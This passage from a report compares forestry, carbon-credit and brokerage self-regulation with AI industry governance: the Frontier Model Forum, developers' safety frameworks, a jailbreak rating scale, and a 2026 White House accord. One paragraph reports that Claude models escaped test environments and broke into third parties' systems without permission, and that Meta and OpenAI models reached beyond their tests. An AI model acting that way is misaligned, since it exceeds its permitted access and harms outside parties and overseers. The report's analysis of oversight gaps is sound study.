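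Studies suggest that Verra and Gold Standard issued many more credits than real reductions justified. iDiv reports that 48 Verra forest projects had received up to 228 million credits by the end of 2022, of which only about 35 million probably represented real reductions, an excess of around 190 million. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues applied their results to the whole market and estimated an excess of about 50 million stove credits under the two standards combined.

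None of these researchers calculated an error rate for everything Verra or Gold Standard has certified, so nobody can say precisely how much of the difference between them is due to forest projects. Much of Gold Standard's early work was in renewable energy, but the wind studies did not examine Gold Standard projects separately. Gold Standard also credits tree planting, and *Carbon credit markets integrity challenges and emergent responses*, in *10 New Insights in Climate Science*, warns that tree-planting projects also tend to overestimate the carbon they store.

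Even the stove comparison is uncertain because developers choose which standard to use. Careful developers may prefer Gold Standard because its label appeals to demanding buyers, in which case some of the accuracy comes from the developers rather than the rules. Buyers who want another opinion can consult rating companies or the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which assesses crediting programmes and their methodologies. The council's approval can help buyers avoid weak rules, but it does not measure how much forest a particular project saved or how often families use their new stoves.

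## The Frontier Model Forum: members, money and powers

FSC, PEFC, Gold Standard and Verra can each withhold a label or a credit from a company that breaks their rules. The Frontier Model Forum, the main industry body for companies that build the most capable AI models, has neither to withhold. It publishes guidance, passes safety information between its members and manages research grants.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, set out plans to develop technical evaluations and a public library of solutions to support good practice across the industry. Confino (2023) reports in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that the same four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, had agreed voluntary AI safeguards with the White House earlier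 that month. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024.

No company seems to have joined since. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six members in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US congressional subcommittee. They did not include xAI, which makes the Grok models, or any Chinese developer.

### Who can join and who decides

The Frontier Model Forum is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and chambers of commerce. Such organizations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it.

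The Forum's *Membership* page sets out three criteria for joining:

- **Capability.** The company must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- **A track record of safety.** It must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must also support safety research, including evaluations by third parties, and have a review process that could delay or suspend a model's release.
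- **A commitment to contribute.** It must take part in the Forum's activities and help to pay for its safety work for at least three years.

For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer almost a year behind the leader could therefore meet this technical requirement. The Forum chose the definition to include more companies.

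The safety criterion is the closest thing the Forum has to a rule for its members. It requires a company to show that its review process could delay a release, but not that the process has ever done so.

Each member appoints one director, according to a copy of the Forum's first tax return on Siviq, a website that reproduces non-profits' filings. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists the six directors.

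| Company | Director | Job at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director of AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
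| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

At least four of the six work in policy or external affairs. They may understand safety research well, but their jobs involve representing their employers to governments and the public.

The companies that would have to follow any Frontier Model Forum rule hold all the power to write it, and no academic, campaigner or customer sits on the board. By contrast, FSC's constitution gives business a third of the vote, and even PEFC has a trade union federation among its voting members.

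The Forum's first tax return, which covers July 2023 to June 2024, lists four of the board's five voting members as independent. On the US tax form, independence depends mainly on whether the organisation itself pays a director or does business with them. An employee of a member company can meet that test, so "independent" here does not mean independent of the AI industry.

Members' fees pay for the Forum. The annual report gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. If four members paid in 2024 and six in 2025, each contributed $500,000 a year, although this is an inference from the totals, not a published fee. Spending on programmes rose from 55% to 61% of the budget, while administration fell from 42% to 35%.

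In its first year the Forum had no whistleblower policy and no independent audit of its accounts. This is not very surprising, since it hired its first employee apart from the director in March 2024. It had a conflict-of-interest policy, which requires directors to sign a statement every year and some people to disclose financial interests and family ties. Such a policy can help identify a director with a private stake in a supplier, but it does little to address the interest every director has through their job.

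### The promised advisory board

At its launch, the Frontier Model Forum promised to bring in outsiders. It planned to consult civil society and governments about its work "in the coming weeks" and to set up an advisory board of people with diverse backgrounds and perspectives within months.

The Forum's public record contains no account of that consultation. Its *Publications* page lists news and reports back to the day of the launch, but has no summary of who took part or what they recommended. The Forum may have held private conversations, but outsiders cannot tell whether these changed anything.

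The Forum repeated its promise of an advisory board in October 2023, in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. An earlier version of its description of itself still referred to a future "global advisory board" with leaders from academia and civil society. The current version mentions only the board of company representatives, and there is no public sign that the Forum ever appointed an advisory board.

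Outside experts contribute to the Forum's work. For example, biosafety specialists from inside and outside the companies met every two months and helped shape three of its papers. But the Forum decides which experts to invite and what to ask them. An advisory board could have raised subjects that the companies preferred to avoid, although it could not have outvoted them.

### Guidance and shared secrets

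By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. Most explain how developers can test for dangerous capabilities or protect their models. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), for instance, deals with the difficulty of setting thresholds for hacking ability in developers' safety frameworks. All six members have published such frameworks.

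One brief from March 2025 covers what companies should disclose about their tests for biological risks. It sorts the information into three tiers: public, shared only with trusted experts, and private. There is good reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of a model's biological abilities could help someone misuse them. But the tiers reflect the preliminary views of member companies, which also have commercial reasons to keep bad results quiet.

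The Forum's guidance is not binding, but it could influence binding rules. The Forum contributes to formal standards work and responded to five US government consultations between September 2024 and March 2026. At the June 2026 hearing, Meserole (2026) told Congress that he would not advocate specific policy measures. He then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing channels for sharing information, which include the Forum's own, instead of creating new ones. The advice may be sound and may not count as lobbying under the Forum's policy, but it is still an attempt to influence public policy.

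Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who wrote a book on lobbying, expected something like this when the Forum began. He told Confino that regulators "will always be behind" because companies know how their models work from the inside. He thought it was up to policymakers to keep the industry from writing lax rules.

The Forum's most distinctive product is an agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. Suppose one company discovers a way to trick its model into ignoring its safeguards. The same trick may well work on a rival's model, but a company may hesitate to share it because of trade secrets or antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The agreement gives members legal protection and a secure way to warn one another. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the three categories it covers:

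- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, including ways around its safeguards.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and the category includes information about who might be behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

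The agreement is voluntary, so a company that finds a flaw in its own model does not have to tell the others. Information initially went only to member companies. The *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum planned to test sharing with other AI companies.

That update, from the Forum itself, is the main public evidence that the system works. It does not give the number of warnings, how quickly they arrived or whether any company fixed a serious flaw because of one. Some secrecy is unavoidable because publishing the flaws would help attackers, but the Forum could release totals without describing any flaw.

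### The AI Safety Fund

In late 2023 the Forum's four founding members and a group of philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme of research grants. The donors were Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the McGovern Foundation and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund is larger than the Forum's combined revenue for 2024 and 2025.

The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on subjects including biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents.

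One grant helped SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, develop the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, some with photographs or microscope images, measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Companies, academics and regulators can all use the test. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing models on bacterial threats but delayed publishing them pending a review of whether the prompts themselves could be dangerous.

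An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, originally managed the fund. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum, which is run by six AI developers, now manages grants for research that could reveal faults in their products. There is no evidence that it has rejected a proposal for that reason. But researchers who hope for another grant may hesitate to criticise the companies, and an independent manager gave them some protection from that pressure.

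### A scale for rating jailbreaks

When many people report flaws in AI models at once, two companies may disagree about how serious a particular jailbreak is. The Forum began work on this problem in 2026. A jailbreak is a repeatable technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks produce nothing of practical use, while others could give an attacker dangerous abilities.

The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a common scale for jailbreaks that involve cyber threats. Assessors score each jailbreak in four categories: how much capability it adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The combined scores determine its tier. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compared the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary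 software.

A common scale lets companies fix the most dangerous problems first. It could also help outsiders judge a company's response, if the company publishes its ratings. However, the Forum has not said that a high rating obliges anyone to fix the problem by a deadline. It is also still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they don't, a company could dispute any rating it disliked.

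The Forum has invited public comments on the first version until 21 December 2026. It will review them "in consultation with our members" and decide which to include. Gold Standard also leaves such decisions to its own staff and experts, but those experts do not formally represent the companies its rules cover.

### What the Forum cannot do

If a member released a powerful model without carrying out the tests it had promised, it would not break any binding Forum rule on testing. The Forum does not send auditors to check. A researcher who suspected that the tests had been skipped would find no public complaints procedure. The other members might in theory force the company out, but no expulsion is publicly known, and an expelled company would lose neither a certificate nor the right to sell its model.

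The Forum therefore does little of what a full standards system does. It helps write guidance, which amounts to a second-party standard because its writers work for the firms it covers. It does not check whether members follow the guidance, supervise anyone else who checks, or control what companies may claim about their safety.

The Forum has no penalty comparable to the loss of FSC's label. FSC has no legal powers, but it can hurt a company's sales by taking away the label, because buyers want it. Futurism put too much weight on government when it called the Forum "mostly symbolic" at its launch because no government could enforce its rules with fines or other penalties.

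The Forum's defenders can reply that it was built to share knowledge, not to certify anyone. Its mandates are to identify good practice, advance research and help companies, governments and others share information. Meserole told Congress that he joined because the public would need trusted channels for learning about frontier AI's abilities and risks. An organisation that punished its members might also learn less from them, because companies would be slower to report flaws that it could use against them. Aviation has confidential reporting schemes for similar reasons.

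The Forum never tried to be a regulator, which is a good answer to the charge that it has failed as one. "Capture" is also an awkward word for the Forum, because the industry has controlled it from the beginning. But in aviation, confidential reporting works alongside regulators and accident investigators, and the Forum's design leaves regulation and investigation to others. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

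The defence is also weaker where customers or legislators treat membership as evidence that a company is careful. They might reasonably do so, because the Forum requires a "track record of safety". The Forum has not published how it checks that record at admission, or whether it checks it again later.

### The Partnership on AI and Access Now

The Partnership on AI, an older body, gave campaigners seats that the Forum did not. Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, so four of the Forum's six members had already tried a different model. The founders planned a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members, and non-profits joined alongside companies. At its launch, the Forum praised the Partnership's work and promised to support it.

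Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had a shrinking role there. It had hoped to influence companies' behavior but had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now was also campaigning for a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, a position the Partnership had not adopted.

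One resignation is limited evidence, and many other non-profits stayed. But Access Now did not complain that companies had outvoted it on a particular rule. The Partnership mostly produced research and recommendations, which its corporate members could ignore whoever sat on the board. In FSC, an environmental group's vote can help block a rule that timber companies must follow to keep their certificates. If the Forum had appointed its advisory board, that board's members would have had even less power than Access Now did, because they could only have advised a body whose own guidance is optional.

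## Developers' own safety frameworks

AI developers write their own safety frameworks, whereas a forest owner who wants the FSC label has to follow rules that other people wrote. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept them.

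METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 explain how the company can update its policy, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

### How a framework works

Most frameworks follow roughly the same steps:

1. The developer describes a dangerous capability and the level at which it could cause severe harm. This level is the threshold.
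2. It tests its models for that capability as it builds them.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must put certain safeguards in place, such as filters on the model's answers or protection against theft.
4. Senior staff decide whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, "high" and "critical", for each type of risk it tracks. A model that reaches the high threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the critical threshold needs them during development too. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision.

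A model can trigger a safety threshold if its developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability. In August 2026 OpenAI tested Astra, a model it had not yet released, and concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for interpreting it. The company can also depart from safeguards it has described without outside approval, as long as it tracks noteworthy changes and reports them, usually in its next risk report.

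### One threshold in practice

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much these decisions depend on judgement. It reflects the worry that AI could speed up AI research so much that every other danger arrives before anyone can prepare for it.

Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. It can have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms, they would instead improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

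Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) traces what happened next through Anthropic's reports and stock market filings. In August the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

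On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The two statements are compatible, but outsiders have little way to test the one made to investors, because Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

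Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic only to the measures its policy lists for the company, which are less ambitious than those it lists for the whole industry. The company list includes research into stronger security, comprehensive logs of Anthropic's AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The industry list includes a strong argument that even a malicious insider, possibly the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of the industry measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

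The threshold also makes outside review compulsory when a risk report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed it and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Since Anthropic based its November decision on future models, it could argue that no current model triggers the requirement.

On 30 November Anthropic went further than its own list when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei still rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and the company can continue building new models while their release is paused.

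### Who checks

These frameworks are first-party standards, and developers mostly check their own compliance. Anthropic, for example, sets public safety goals and grades its own progress. In October 2026 it reported that it had met one goal almost three months early, after its automated system for finding jailbreaks performed well compared with the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section in which the company's own model, Claude, reviews part of the risk assessment.

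Self-checking can turn up lapses. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk to be minimal. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work. That reason is fair, but a sawmill certified under a forest standard could not double its own audit interval after missing an audit.

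Anthropic has taken several steps towards third-party checking. About once a year, an outside reviewer assesses whether the company followed its own procedures. Its policy bars organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic from reviewing its risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to keep the company to its mission, must approve the reviewers and can demand a review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the Trust had not demanded one for the August report. Amodei has also committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside it with access similar to an employee's.

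As an invited reviewer, METR wrote that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Few sawmill auditors criticise a client so openly. But METR could not suspend anything, and Anthropic's policy does not oblige the company to act on a reviewer's criticism.

Anthropic also controls much of what the public can learn from a review. METR had access to extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions.

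Google DeepMind promises less, saying it involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". An analysis of its latest framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the stricter security standards as welcome, but the governance section as thin and the framework as still dependent on internal judgement.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause the development and deployment of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research centre. The February 2026 rewrite made that promise conditional on what competitors do.

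Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the rest. The current policy therefore promises to delay development in two situations, both of which apply only to models past the automated research threshold:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor will soon build such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
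- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose three companies are level with one another, and two have excellent safeguards while the third has poor ones. Neither promise applies, so the third company's poor safeguards are enough to release Anthropic from its duty to wait. Anthropic says in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing anyway, but it does not commit to doing so.

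Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In his view, readers who took the old promise as unconditional had misread it. His argument is a reasonable defence against the charge of bad faith, but it also means the original promise was weaker than it looked.

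OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, allowing itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required the company to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A forum post comparing the two versions, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new one better organised but argued that it "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Google DeepMind argued in February 2025 that one company's security measures lose much of their social value if the rest of the field does not adopt them.

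The companies are right that a lone pause might achieve little. But if every developer may relax its framework because another has, a single defection can loosen all the frameworks, and each company can blame another. The timber companies face the same prisoner's dilemma, except that FSC's rules do not soften when a rival label is laxer. A company that finds FSC's rules too strict has to give up its certificate, and its customers can see that it has.

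Changing the rules is also much easier for a developer. If timber companies wanted a clause suspending FSC's logging rules wherever competitors ignored them, FSC's environmental chamber could block it alone. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it "in consultation with" the Trust, whose trustees cannot veto it. Customers, campaigners and governments have no vote. The trustees' wider powers are also limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule them.

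This makes revision fast. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, whereas FSC's assembly has to meet only once every three years. AI changes much faster than forestry, and some of the revisions made the policy stricter. The April version gave the Trust its power over outside reviews. Other revisions loosened the policy. In May 2025, eight days before activating its security standard for a new model, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company said the dangers in question did not call for protection against such people.

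### What independent graders found

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers in July on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Outside experts assign the grades, which convert to a US grade-point scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI had 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

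In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the French non-profit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the frameworks would have scored 52%. Most of the 12 lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a clear threshold for pausing development.

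| Developer | Future of Life Institute, grade for frameworks (July 2026) | SaferAI, score (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | C- | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

The two gradings produce almost the same order, although the SaferAI scores predate the 2026 revisions. The index's reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported.

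The Future of Life Institute is not neutral, since it organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. In 2025, Google DeepMind objected that neither organisation's grades took all of DeepMind's safety work into account. This is a fair point about SaferAI's scores, which depend on what a company has written down. A developer could have excellent practices and a vague framework, or the reverse. But outsiders can hold a company only to what it has published, so a vague framework is a fault even if the work behind it is good.

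### What the law adds

Governments have begun to build on these frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and comply with it. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission.

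New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It follows California's model, including the requirement that developers comply with their published frameworks. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue, so the damage to its reputation from a state lawsuit might matter more than the fine.

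Neither law makes developers hire an outside auditor. Illinois is the first state to require one. Its law requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House accord of 2026 also promises auditors, but the arrangement is voluntary.

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must write a safety framework, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office. For the riskiest models they must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in another way that it complies. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but a company that does so may also be breaking the Act. The European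 Commission can fine companies that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies still have some control over which promises become enforceable. Anthropic's policy leaves legal requirements that differ from or go beyond it to separate documents. OpenAI (2026) has likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. If the legal document contains only what the law requires, a company could break a more ambitious voluntary promise without breaking the framework that California can enforce. SB 53 would still prohibit the company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

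## The 2026 White House accord and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A safety framework covers one company, but in September 2026 two plans for common rules became public in the United States. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were designing a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under government supervision. Then, on 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Donald Trump.

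### FINRA, the brokers' regulator

The three companies' model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules on matters such as what a broker may recommend to a customer, and its examiners inspect firms for compliance.

Much of FINRA's power comes from the law, which requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. More than 3,000 firms belong, and their fees pay for it. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and can bar an individual broker from the industry. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million for misleading customers and other failures. A broker expelled by FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a timber company can still sell wood after FSC expels it.

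FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so the brokers cannot outvote everyone else. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, in separate contests for small, mid-sized and large firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules. A broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Brokers pay for FINRA and have a large say in it, but they can't rewrite its rules by themselves or leave it and stay in business.

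### A self-regulator without a supervisor

Google published a proposal in June 2026, and in July Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed that the US set up a body to test the most advanced models before developers release them. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs top specialists and a lot of computing power. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Google and Anthropic on a body that grew out of this idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

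The companies first wanted federal oversight, under a plan that the US Treasury backed. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). On 24 September, The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead without the government. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, and had not announced a launch by early December.

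The tentatively named Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, a job FSC leaves to a separate company, ASI.

Less is known about how the Authority would govern itself. Its working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive, but the companies have not announced an appointment. They also have not said who would sit on the board, how members would vote or what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules. Hassabis's essay suggests that industry would pay, but he was describing a body that the United States would create, so his funding plan may not apply to the Authority.

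Removing the government's role changes the FINRA model a great deal. If the Authority decided that a new AI model needed three more months of testing, a developer only one month ahead of its rivals could resign and release the model the same day, because the Authority would have no law behind it. Resigning would hurt the developer only if customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership, as some timber buyers insist on the FSC label.

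Antitrust law is another difficulty, because competitors who agree on when they may release products risk breaking it. In 1975 the US Supreme Court exempted the stock exchanges' fixed commissions from antitrust law because the SEC supervised them. An AI body without such a supervisor could not count on the same protection, so its founders might be wary of giving it the power to delay a rival's model.

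### The accord of 29 September

The accord came five days after The Information's report. Its formal title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed the accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

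Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord. Gold (2026) first reported, in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, that the idea came from Zuckerberg's conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape the text, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. By comparison, FSC's founders negotiated for about three years before their first assembly, with environmental groups and unions taking part.

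Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use. They cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other people's systems.
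2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Recent disclosures by AI companies prompted the line about breaking into systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into third parties' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

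Outside auditors add real scrutiny for companies that have mostly checked themselves. However, the auditors assess whether a company's controls work, and each company designs its own. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a weak control works as intended. Auditors likewise approved cookstove projects that had followed an overly generous methodology.

The board committee also depends on the company it oversees. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can decide who sits on its board and could remove an independent director who asked hard questions.

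The accord came with no penalties and no timetable. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". But none of the four layers lets one company inspect another. The closest thing to mutual policing is a promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

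### Auditors by 31 December

Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who knows the FINRA model well, having chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. That could give the planned Authority some official backing, though an official's permission is much weaker than a law requiring companies to join.

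The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate inadequate fixes or late incident reports. One of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

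Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force also has no statutory authority. A company that ignored the warning would not face a fine from the task force, but the government could put pressure on the company in other ways, for example as a customer.

On 3 December the White House published dates that the task force had agreed with all six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

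| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

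These dates make it easier to check whether companies are complying with the accord. By New Year's Day, each company should be able to name its auditor to anyone who asks, a year before Illinois starts to require outside audits by law. But the companies have not agreed on a deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could hire an auditor in December and still have no completed audit a year later.

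The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. Each company writes its own standards, so the six companies could end up with six different minimums.

Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays the bill. A sawmill does the same under FSC's rules, but it can choose only among certifiers that ASI has approved. The Authority might one day approve AI auditors in the same way, but it will probably not exist when the companies appoint their first auditors.

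### Who joined what

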